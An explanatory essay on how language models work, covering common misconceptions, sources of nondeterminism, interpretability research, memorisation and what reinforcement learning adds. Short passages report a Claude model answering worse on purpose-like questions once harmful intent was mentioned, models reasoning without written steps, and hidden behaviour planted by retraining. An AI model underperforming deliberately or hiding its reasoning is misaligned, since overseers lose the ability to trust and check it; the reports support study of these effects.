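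In Andrej Karpathy's view, engineers should spend more of their time collecting, cleaning and labelling data, and a team can change what a program does without changing its code. He also warned that programs trained on data can fail silently, for example by picking up a bias in that data, and that people may have to choose between a less accurate model they understand and a more accurate one they do not.

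Narayanan and Kapoor point out in their essay that social media recommendation systems run on learned models, but the hand-written code around those models can reach about a million lines. Karpathy's account describes the learned part of such a product well but leaves out much of the rest.

### Lin's map of misconceptions

In a paper published in *PNAS Nexus* in July 2026, Lin argues that six common misconceptions about language models each start from something true and then blur at least one of four distinctions. The first is between a model's training and the product people use, and the second is between the probabilities a model has learned and any single reply. The third is among the three places where information can be stored (weights, current text and outside storage), and the fourth is between skill at a task and being an agent with aims.

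| Misconception | What is true in it | What it overlooks |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Pretraining teaches them to predict the next token | Later training, tools and the rest of the product |
| They are the average of the internet | Training fits the patterns in a huge body of text | They also learn rare patterns, and prompts and settings affect which ones appear |
| They only memorise | They reproduce some passages word for word | Most output combines patterns from many sources |
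| They remember everything about a user, or nothing | Use does not change the weights | A product may save information elsewhere |
| Post-training is a removable filter | Some products do have separate filters | Post-training changes the weights themselves |
| They think like people, or understand nothing | They do many tasks without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is different from having beliefs or aims |

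Research gives some support to the description of language models as "just autocomplete." McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression*, traced surprising weaknesses in the models, such as trouble counting words or reversing a list, to their training to predict text. But The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* objects that newspapers love printing this description because it sounds sophisticated and seems to justify ignoring the technology.

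The word "autocomplete" describes both how a model produces output and what its training rewarded. After reinforcement learning, a model still writes one token at a time, but its probabilities are no longer just estimates of what a person would write next. When the tokens form a search query or a command, predicting them amounts to choosing an action.

Lin also cites two medical trials to show why people should judge the whole arrangement. In the first, doctors who could use GPT-4 scored only 2 percentage points higher on diagnosis than doctors with ordinary resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher. In the second, the doctor and the AI assessed each case separately, and the AI then wrote a synthesis. Doctors' accuracy was 82% to 85%, compared with 75% for those using ordinary resources. Both trials used the same model, so calling it "autocomplete" doesn't explain why the results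 differed.

There is also evidence for the claim that models only memorise. *The mosaic memory of large language models* (2026) cites studies in which models had memorised personal information, copyrighted text and parts of the tests that researchers use to score them. But a system that only looked up stored text would have nothing to return for a request it had never seen. Shalizi, who calls models a new form of information retrieval, explains that training teaches a model which different-looking passages to treat as similar, so it can respond to a new request by drawing on what followed many related passages.

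Lin proposes checking whether a given output matches the training data. This is sensible, but outsiders often cannot do it because most developers keep their data private. A search for exact matches would also miss output that uses another writer's argument or structure without credit, which Lin considers a more common problem.

Lin is less convincing on understanding. Lin asserts that language models have no human-like understanding, unified beliefs or consciousness, but concludes that the paper's framework does not settle whether they "genuinely understand". Philosophers disagree about what consciousness requires, so a description of how models work cannot by itself rule it out. Shalizi would make the opposite objection, that Lin credits models with abstraction and multistep reasoning that they only appear to have.

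Lin argues in part that models lack persistent learning and a stable internal state. This is true of the fixed weights, but Lin elsewhere tells readers to judge the deployed system, and an agent that saves notes and consults them a week later has some of both. The remaining disagreement is partly over how much of human understanding depends on having a body and experiences, which test scores cannot settle.

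### Where the views part

The most useful points of comparison between these views are whether a model's behaviour is deterministic and predictable, how far data limits it, whether its abilities emerge without being planned, and why it fails. Some entries below are implications of a view that its defenders may not have stated this way.

| View | Determinism and predictability | Limit set by data | Unplanned abilities | Main causes of failure |
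|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software view | The same input gives the same output, so behaviour is predictable | A model cannot go beyond its data | None, since people put every ability there | Bad data or bad code |
| Rapid-progress view | Overall progress is easier to predict than particular behaviour | More data, computing power and reinforcement learning push the limit back | Common as training grows | Too little ability so far, or training that rewarded the wrong thing |
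| Normal technology | Good average scores can hide unreliable behaviour | Experience of real work is slow to collect | Possible, but slow to affect society | Real use differs from testing |
| Cultural technology | Each reply is a sample from many likely ones | Models are weakest on what is rare or new in the data | New combinations of what people have written | No conception of truth, and unusual cases |
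| Simulator | Behaviour depends on the character the text calls for | The data supplies the range of characters | A new prompt can bring out an unknown character | The wrong character for the task |
| Software 2.0 | The program runs like any other, but nobody can read its rules | The data does much of the work of source code | Training may find solutions nobody thought of | Gaps and biases in the examples |

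Several of these explanations can be true of one failure. When Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule, the correct policy may have been missing from the text the chatbot worked from, as the software view would suggest. The chatbot may also have produced what a helpful airline employee would plausibly say, or received a question that was rare in its training data. An engineer could test the first explanation by adding the correct policy to the chatbot's text, the second by changing the instructions about its role, and the third by comparing its answers to common and unusual questions. Someone who sees AI as normal technology would also ask why the airline let the chatbot answer customers before anyone had tested it on refunds.

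## Whether language models are deterministic, and whether that makes them predictable

A language model is deterministic in the sense that it produces the same words whenever its weights, the text it receives, the random numbers and the arithmetic are all the same. Products rarely keep all of these fixed, so a person who asks ChatGPT the same question twice will usually get different answers.

A model that gives the same answer every time can still give an answer that nobody expected. Determinism therefore doesn't make a model's behaviour predictable, meaning that someone can say what the model will do without running it, though people who take the software view often conclude that it does.

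Hydari and Iqbal sort the variation in AI agents by the layer at which it enters.

| Layer | What can vary | What someone would have to hold fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing tokens | Random numbers | The seed and the settings |
| Running the model | Rounding, the version of the model | Hardware, software and the number of requests handled together |
| Assembling the input | Search results, saved notes, instructions | The exact text the model received |
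| Interpreting the output | Retries, time-outs, filters | The rules and the timing |
| Tools and surroundings | Web pages, databases, the clock | A recording of every result |
| Effect on the business | Small differences that add up | Nothing directly, so people have to measure it |

A developer with enough control over the computers can make both the model's computation and its choice of tokens repeatable. An AI travel agent can still produce different results on two runs if an airline changes its fares between them.

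### Temperature and seeds

The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities. Suppose three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, the scores don't change, and the top token's probability is *e*² divided by *e*² + *e* + 1, or 67%. At a temperature of 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, and the top token's probability rises to 87%.

| Score | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 |
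|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 87% | 67% | 51% |
| 1 | 12% | 24% | 31% |
| 0 | 2% | 9% | 19% |

To choose a token, the program draws a number between 0 and 1. With three possible tokens and a temperature of 1, for example, a number below 0.67 might select the most likely token, one between 0.67 and 0.91 the second most likely, and a higher number the least likely. These random-looking numbers usually come from a formula that depends entirely on a starting number, called the seed, so the same seed produces the same numbers in the same order.

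Hydari and Iqbal supply a short script that demonstrates this by loading two copies of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and giving both the same seed. On an ordinary processor, the two copies should write the same 40 tokens, even though each token is drawn at random. Some companies let customers set a seed when they use a model over the internet, but may promise only to try to reproduce the same output, because the computers running the model can change.

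Dividing by zero is undefined, so programs handle a temperature of zero by always choosing the token with the highest score. This removes the random draw, but it can also make the writing repetitive.

### Rounding at temperature zero

Even at a temperature of zero, most services sometimes answer the same question differently. Computers keep a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a total can depend on the order in which the numbers are added. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits would add 4 to 1,230, get 1,234 and round that to 1,230. Adding another 4 would give 1,230 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would add 8 to 1,230, get 1,238 and round that to 1,240.

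Real computers keep more digits, but they do a huge number of additions for every token. Horace He added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, as reported in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025).

Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do many additions at once and might combine the results in whatever order they finish. He argues that this isn't what happens when language models run. A chip that multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times got exactly the same result every time. The order changes because a server handles requests from many users together, and its software splits up the sums differently for a small group of requests than for a large one.

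Whether such a server is deterministic depends on what counts as its input. Given the same set of requests, it will return the same set of answers. But each user controls only one of those requests and can't see the rest, so the same question may get different answers at different times.

He tested this on Qwen3-235B, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights, by sending it the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. It gave 80 different answers, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens, which ended partway through a sentence about Feynman's birth. Then 992 gave the birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". Both are true, but the two groups continued differently, and the 992 later diverged from one another as well.

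He then replaced the relevant code with versions that add numbers in the same order regardless of how many requests arrive together, and all 1,000 answers were identical. The new code is slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a batch of requests that normally took 26 seconds took 42. Within weeks, LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) announced a similar mode for SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. Engineers can therefore remove variation at temperature zero if they accept slower answers, but most services have evidently preferred speed.

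Rounding can also change whether an answer is right. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four small models, always selecting the most probable token, in 12 hardware settings that combined two kinds of chip, two chip counts and three batch sizes. For one reasoning model with 7 billion weights, accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the settings. The variation disappeared when the computers used 32-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones.

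That competition has only 30 problems, so a 9-point difference is fewer than three problems. On a set of 500 problems, the same model's accuracy varied by about 1 point. The result is a good reason to distrust small differences between models on short tests, but it doesn't mean rounding makes models unreliable in general.

Yuan and colleagues also recorded the word at which one of these splits began. In one setting, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the program picked "have" instead. Reasoning models write thousands of tokens before they answer, so an early difference can grow over a long stretch of text.

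Such close calls are fairly rare. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same requests 50 times and compared the probabilities of the ten likeliest tokens at each step. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and only about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The noise mattered when several tokens were plausible and was negligible when a token's probability was close to 0 or 1. This follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities, in which raising a token's score by 0.01 raises a probability of 50% by about 0.25 percentage points, but a probability of 99% by only about 0.01. They tested models of up to 12 billion weights on single chips, and models that run across many chips may vary more.

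### Knowing the rule without knowing the result

Some very simple processes are hard to predict even though they are deterministic, meaning that chance plays no part in them. Take a number *x* between 0 and 1, replace it with 4*x*(1 − *x*), and repeat. Starting from 0.2 gives 4 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.64, then 4 × 0.64 × 0.36 = 0.9216. The table compares that sequence with one that starts from 0.200001.

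| Step | Starting from 0.2 | Starting from 0.200001 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.58542 | 0.58538 |
| 10 | 0.14784 | 0.14875 |
| 15 | 0.00394 | 0.01072 |
| 20 | 0.82001 | 0.03137 |

On average, the gap roughly doubles at each step until it is as large as the numbers themselves. Someone who knows the exact rule but knows the starting number to only five decimal places can't predict the number at step 20.

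Most small differences in a language model's scores disappear when it chooses a token, because a score of 2.001 leads to the same choice as a score of 2.000 unless another token's score is almost equal. But if the token does change, the model has a different text to continue, and nothing brings the two versions back together.

Different tokens may change only the wording of a chatbot's reply, but they can change what an agent does. Hydari and Iqbal describe a customer service agent handling a disputed refund, whose next few tokens could form a command to look up the order or to pass the case to a member of staff. They give these options made-up probabilities of 64% and 20%. A run that looks up the order might find that the parcel never arrived and refund the customer at once, while a run that passes the case on leaves the customer in a queue. In their similar database example, a few extra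 tokens turn a search for "active" customers into a search for "active" and "pending" ones.

These choices add up over a long task. An agent that takes 20 steps, with a 95% chance of making its usual choice at each, will follow its whole usual path only 36% of the time. Many of the other runs may still end well, but because the path varies, a manager who watches one successful run learns rather little about the next.

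With a fixed seed and fixed arithmetic, the agent would take the same path each time, provided that its tools also returned the same results. But this would not let anyone work out the path in advance, just as Turing could not foresee what his own much simpler programs would do. So the reasoning in *Quoine v B2C2*, which depended on what the programmer had known, would not suit a language model even in a deterministic mode.

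### Changes of wording

People seldom send exactly the same text twice, and a deterministic mode doesn't guarantee consistent answers when they ask for the same thing in different words. In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) therefore distinguish identical output from two looser kinds of stability. A model can give each kind of answer at a stable rate over many runs, or it can keep the meaning of its answers the same while the wording varies, which would probably be enough for most users.

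Joshi and colleagues found that models which looked perfectly reliable on the standard wording of a task had a substantial chance of failing when someone paraphrased it, reordered it or added noise. They also found that some dangerous replies came up only after repeated sampling, so a tester who ran each request once at temperature zero would have missed them. This is evidence against judging a model by a single run, but their conclusion that "deterministic inference kills" goes too far. They also call deterministic output extremely valuable for debugging.

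A change of wording can also alter a model's answers for a reason that researchers can identify. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When the researchers added a statement to each question suggesting that the user intended to use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about the same as guessing. They traced much of the drop to a single pattern of internal activity connected with refusing requests, and suppressing that pattern raised accuracy to 93%.

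Claude 3.5 Haiku is an old model, and an announcement of harmful intent is not a trivial edit. A person might also give a wrong answer on purpose in that situation. But the questions had not changed, and somebody who knew only that the model had answered all 129 correctly would have predicted the second result very badly.

### What the weights reveal

Anyone can download Qwen3 and look at all of its weights. Each weight sets how strongly one part of the network affects another. Its effect on the output depends on the text being processed and on billions of other weights, so a weight, unlike a line in a tax calculator, doesn't do the same job every time the program runs.

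Some weights are misleading. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes the hope of reading a network the way people read a computer program, and one obstacle to it. Two parts of a network can have a strong connection that looks important but is useless or even harmful to what the model does. Anthropic's researchers had earlier found many connections in Claude 3.5 Haiku that went unused over millions of tokens, because the parts they joined were never active together.

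Trying every input is also impossible. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 possible texts of just 20 tokens.

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the calculations inside a model do. They have recovered complete algorithms from some small models, but commercial models are much harder to decipher. Neurons, small units of the network that become active in response to certain patterns, are a natural place to start, but for years the results were discouraging. One image model had a well-known neuron that became active for cars seen from the front and also for the faces of cats. Many researchers concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts together to save space. In 2023 a project at OpenAI found that only about 1.7% of a model's neurons made sense, even by its most generous measure.

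Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed position. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activity separately. Another 7% or so have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Many neurons that seemed to mix unrelated things turn out to have started with one idea and expanded to related ones. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the sequence "iy". The cat and car neuron apparently responded to a V shape that both have, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

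Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Other work is consistent with it. In a follow-up from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that short descriptions of neurons could be used to predict how they would behave. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron responds to two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely.

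In the same news report, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton and Cammarata could both be about right, because they are measuring different things. A person could know everybody's job in a large company and still not know whether it will cut its prices next month. Similarly, predicting how a model will respond to text nobody has tried yet requires knowing how its neurons combine on that text.

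The pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) raises this point in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* by returning to the original aims of interpretability research. In a founding paper of 2021, researchers observed that people keep discovering new abilities and problems "even years after a large model is trained", and hoped that interpretability might help them anticipate such problems. So far, readable neurons have been more useful for finding what is already there than for anticipating problems. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), these neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than a classifier trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviour that somebody had hidden in a model by retraining it.

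Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) explained that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that people now learn less from reading a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is the need to investigate past bad conduct, including attacks on real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar shift towards practical problems a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

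The two developments are compatible. Researchers are finding individual parts of a model easier to interpret than most of them expected, but a full account of how those parts produce the model's behaviour is still so far off that two of the leading teams do not make it their main aim.

### Testing in place of foresight

Defenders of the software view can reasonably reply that most uses don't require anyone to foresee a particular output. An insurer can set sensible premiums without knowing which houses will burn down. Developers can forecast a model's loss from the size of its training run, and a company can measure how often a chatbot answers its customers' questions correctly. Software companies employ testers because nobody can foresee everything a large conventional program will do either.

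If a company runs 1,000 typical requests and finds no failures, it can be about 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.3%. That is more than enough for sorting emails into folders, where a mistake does little harm and somebody will notice it. But a service that handles a million requests a day could still fail up to 3,000 times daily.

The estimate also holds only while real requests resemble the tested ones and the product stays the same, so a new version of the model requires new tests. Attackers are a harder problem because they search for the rare request that makes the product fail. Joshi and colleagues point out that in a deterministic product, an attack that has worked once will keep working.

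So the reply holds for many everyday uses, but the software view loses much of its appeal, because a company that relies on testing can't tell from a specification how its model will behave. It has to learn this the way doctors learn about a new drug, by trying it on many cases and counting the results.

Hydari and Iqbal recommend running an agent many times and recording its success rate, keeping a log of every step, and using fixed seeds to help track down faults. They also want each action checked before it takes effect, and ordinary software is still the best tool for this. Nobody can say for certain what a refund agent will decide about a given customer, but a few hand-written lines of code can hold every payment above $200 until staff approve it, whatever the model writes.

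## Whether training data limits what a model can do

Some of the requests that customers send chatbots won't resemble anything in the model's training data, and people who say AI is limited by its data expect it to fail on them. They may be making any of four claims: that a model can't know facts missing from both its data and its input, that it can't do tasks unlike those in its data, that it can't do better than the people who produced the data, or that progress will end when developers run out of text. The claim about facts holds up well. The others fail as general rules, though each has real evidence behind it.

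### Facts missing from the data

A model whose training data ends in June can't know who won an election that November unless something in its input reveals the result. Making the model more capable wouldn't help, because text written before June can't include the result.

Models also have trouble with facts that rarely appear in their training data. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) counted how often 4,029 concepts, such as "goldfish" and "abbey", appeared in the training data of 34 image models. Performance rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of examples. If that amount were 10 percentage points, raising a model's accuracy on a rare bird from 40% to 70% would take 1,000 times as many pictures. The pattern remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training images that most resembled the test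 images.

Those models recognised or generated images, and they are now old. But *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) had found something similar in language models, which answered a factual question more accurately when more of their training documents dealt with its subject.

Web search gets around much of this limit, because the model can use a fact in its input without having learned it in training. Lin cites a test of up-to-date knowledge on which search results improved GPT-4's accuracy by 33% to 49%. Lin also cites PaperQA2, an agent that finds and reads scientific papers. It answered specialist questions with 85.2% precision, compared with 73.8% for people with PhDs who had internet access and up to a week for each set of questions.

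Models can also output facts that nobody wrote down, if those facts follow from others. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), Treutlein, Choi and colleagues retrained a model on the distances between known cities and one identified only by a code number. The model could then identify that city as Paris. The claim about facts should therefore be amended slightly to say that a model can't learn what its data and input neither contain nor imply. Few people would dispute that, and the same limit applies to historians and detectives.

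### How much a model memorises

Language models store some of their training text, and if they worked mainly by repeating it, they would be poor at anything new. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.1 70B passages from books and calculated how likely it was to continue with exactly the right 50 tokens. For about 42% of the first Harry Potter novel, the probability was at least one half. The model had memorized far less of most of the other books they tested.

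A model has room to memorize only a small part of its training text. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris and colleagues trained small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so a model could reproduce a string only by storing it. They estimated that a model can store about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 70 billion weights could hold about 32 gigabytes. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which is about 60,000 gigabytes of text at four characters per token. Even if compression shrank the text to a tenth of its size, the model could hold only about 0.5 per cent of it. Extrapolating from small models is risky, but the conclusion would hold even if the estimate were wrong by a factor of ten. Most of what a model can do must come from patterns rather than stored text. A Harry Potter novel is an exception, presumably because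 people have copied and quoted it so often.

In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of some of those patterns. They used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would have changed if a particular document had been left out of its training. They applied the method to two Cohere models and five million training documents. The most influential documents often contained the answer to a factual question, but almost never the answer to an arithmetic problem or a question about the slope of a line. For those problems, the influential documents instead showed how to do that kind of calculation, often in computer code. A document that influenced the answer to one slope problem tended to influence the answers to others.

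Five million documents are a small sample of such models' training data, so some of the answers may have been in documents that nobody checked. The result still supports a moderate version of the software view. The models learned their methods from human-written text but could apply them to numbers the text didn't contain.

### A network that learned to add

Researchers can rarely prove that a model uses a general method rather than thousands of special cases. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did so for a tiny network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. The network's task was addition modulo 113, which means adding two numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 100 plus 50 gives 37. The researchers trained the network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and kept the rest for testing.

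The network soon got every training pair right and almost all the others wrong, as a lookup table would. After thousands more rounds of training on the same pairs, its accuracy on the pairs it had never seen rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

Nanda and colleagues then worked out what the network was doing. Its method resembles adding on a clock face with 113 hours, where each number is an angle. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, and a hand that goes past 113 returns to the start, which has the same effect as subtracting 113. The network turned each number into the sine and cosine of such angles and combined them using identities taught in school, such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*. It then scored every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine is 1 when the two match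 and smaller when they don't.

With one ordinary clock, the right answer would score only slightly higher than the closest wrong ones. For 100 plus 50, the right answer, 37, would score 1, and 38 would score 0.998. The network solved this by using five clocks at once, on which adding 1 moves the hand by 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 hours respectively.

| Hours moved for each 1 added | Score for 37 | Score for 38 |
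|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 35 | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| 41 | 1.00 | −0.65 |
| 42 | 1.00 | −0.69 |
| 52 | 1.00 | −0.97 |
| Total | 5.00 | −1.97 |

The table counts the clocks equally, which the real network did not quite do, but it shows why five clocks separate neighbouring answers so well. The network switched from memorising answers to using this method because its training penalised large weights, and the method needs smaller weights than storing thousands of answers does.

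Nobody programmed this method, and no training example contained a sine or a cosine. This refutes the idea that a trained network can only repeat its examples. But the test pairs came from the same table as the training pairs, and the finished network can't subtract, or add modulo 114. It generalised within one task, which doesn't establish what happens when the task changes.

### New combinations of familiar steps

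The best evidence that models fail on unfamiliar tasks comes from experiments in which researchers control all of a model's training data. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on strings of letters and two operations. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. The models had to apply two operations in a row and write out the steps.

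The models were right 100% of the time on combinations they had trained on. When the researchers left one combination out of the training data, such as doing the second operation twice, accuracy on that combination was 0.01%. The models wrote the intermediate steps correctly and then gave the wrong answer. In another version, they gave the right answer after the wrong steps. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, because they added or dropped letters to make four.

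These results are a reason not to treat a model's written reasoning as proof that it has reasoned. Zhao and colleagues conclude that such reasoning depends on how far a question departs from the training data, and they support this with a theorem. Under the theorem, a model's error on new questions is at most its training error, plus a term that grows with the distance between the new questions and the training questions, plus a small allowance for chance. This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't show that a model will fail on questions far from its training data.

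The models trained from scratch had at most 3 billion weights, and their training data covered only two ways to scramble letters. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends when they retrained two larger models, of 8 and 14 billion weights, on the same puzzles. They also found that a model adapted quickly when given about 0.015% of the missing kind of data. That may be the more useful result for developers of commercial models, who can add examples of nearly anything.

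A broader problem is deciding which tasks are unlike the training data. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't measure this for commercial models, because the training data is private. Without a measure, people can dismiss any success by assuming the data contained something similar. A fair test needs tasks that researchers can show are new before they see the model's results.

### Playing better than the teachers

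A model trained to imitate people can outperform everyone it learned from. In *Transcendence* (2024), Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained models on online chess games, excluding players rated above a set limit. The model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 reached about 1,500, as long as it ran at a temperature close to zero.

Suppose that in a position 40% of weak players find the best move, while the other 60% split evenly among six different mistakes. A model that copies these players faithfully gives the best move a probability of 40% and each mistake 10%. At a temperature of 1, it plays as badly as they do. At a temperature near zero, it always plays the most probable move, as if the players had voted. That is the best move here, because the players' mistakes are split among six others.

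This works only when people make different mistakes. If 60% of the players had fallen for the same trap, the model would fall for it every time. The model trained on games by players rated up to 1,500 did not surpass them, apparently because their play was too similar. Voting also can't produce a move that none of the players would have considered, so a model can become only somewhat better than the people it imitates.

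### Learning from trial and reward

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned Go without studying human games. It began by playing against itself almost at random. Before each move, it searched through possible continuations, using its network to suggest moves and estimate who was winning. After each game, training adjusted the network to suggest the moves the search had ranked highest and to predict the winner. As the network improved, so did the searches, which gave it better moves to learn from. After three days and 4.9 million games, it won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

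That earlier version had learned partly from human games, and it too had gone beyond them. Lin describes its 37th move in one game against Lee, which had seemed extremely unlikely for a professional to play but which professionals later adopted. The rules of a game provide unlimited correct feedback, so the quality of the human record hardly matters.

Developers apply the same idea to language models by training them on mathematics and programming problems with checkable answers. There are two important differences. A language model starts from pretraining rather than random play, because random tokens would almost never form a proof. The training also favours the highest-scoring attempts at each problem, so a model learns nothing from a problem if every attempt fails. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that this training can only strengthen what a model could already do occasionally.

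### Whether rewards add abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested that suspicion in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* tries. If a model has probability *p* of solving a problem on each try, it has probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* of solving it within *k* tries. Even a model with a 1% chance per try has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 tries.

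The following invented example uses two problems to show how training can improve a model on one measure while making it worse on the other. The "base model" is the model before reinforcement learning.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Problem A, chance per try | 10% | 90% |
| Problem B, chance per try | 1% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 5.5% | 45% |
| Average pass@256 | 96% | 50% |

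Yue and colleagues found this pattern in models of 7 to 32 billion weights, on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The trained models solved more problems on the first try, but the base models overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On one set of problems, the largest base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 tries. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's work on the 25 hardest school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them.

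Researchers concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time made models more reliable at what they could already do but gave them no new ways to reason. Distillation, which trains a model on reasoning written by a stronger model, did expand the range of problems a model could solve.

Later work supports the view that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on checkable problems, mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. Verma compared a base model with a trained one on 30 problems and found that the base model solved 20 in 64 tries and the trained model 19. Verma's team cancelled a longer training run because of this result, though Verma warns that 30 problems are few and that other recipes might do better. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) cites two other studies. Karan and Du matched the results of RLVR without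 any such training, by sampling a base model's answers more cleverly. Venhoff and colleagues found that the internal activity associated with reasoning steps is already present in base models, and suggest that later training teaches a model when to use those steps.

However, a model can learn to solve new problems even as its pass@256 falls. In the invented example, a trained model could solve a third problem that the base model never solved and still have a lower average. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separated the two effects by following only the problems that a model could not solve at the start. A fair number became solvable during training. The average still fell because most of the training went into problems the model could already solve, which made its answers less varied.

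Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) give the strongest reply in *RL Grokking Recipe*, because they made sure their task was new. They took Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game about factories that sort robots by the colours on a tape, and invented a programming language and a new set of puzzles for it. In one family of puzzles, the program must accept any tape that contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. A model with 4 billion weights solved none of these puzzles in 128 tries.

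Rewarding only complete solutions didn't improve the model, which is consistent with the suspicion. So Sun and colleagues first gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. This raised the rate of complete solutions, though it stayed below 1%. They then switched to rewarding only complete solutions. Accuracy barely changed for about 450 rounds, then rose sharply, and the model eventually solved the whole family of puzzles.

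The researchers' partial credit guided the model to the answer, as a teacher's marks would, but nobody showed the model a solution. On a separate task, models wrote programs to simulate bouncing balls. Those that had learned to handle rotating containers and rotating objects separately made solid progress when both rotated at once. This is far better than the near-zero scores on new combinations in Zhao and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because these models had broad pretraining to build on. They still did badly when a problem required an entirely different kind of solution.

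The two sides were largely studying different problems. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, a controlled 2025 study, found that reinforcement learning produced real gains at 128 tries when pretraining had covered the task only lightly and the practice problems were at the edge of what the model could do. Pretraining covers standard mathematics too heavily to meet the first condition. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) fits this well. Reinforcement learning widened what its models could solve on logic puzzles that are probably rare in pretraining data, but mostly not in mathematics. The paper also cautions that pass@k depends on settings such as temperature.

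Evidence from inside the models is just as mixed. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable role in reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. This is evidence against the finding that reasoning steps exist before that training, though 13 is a small number and a pattern may have been present earlier in a form the method couldn't detect.

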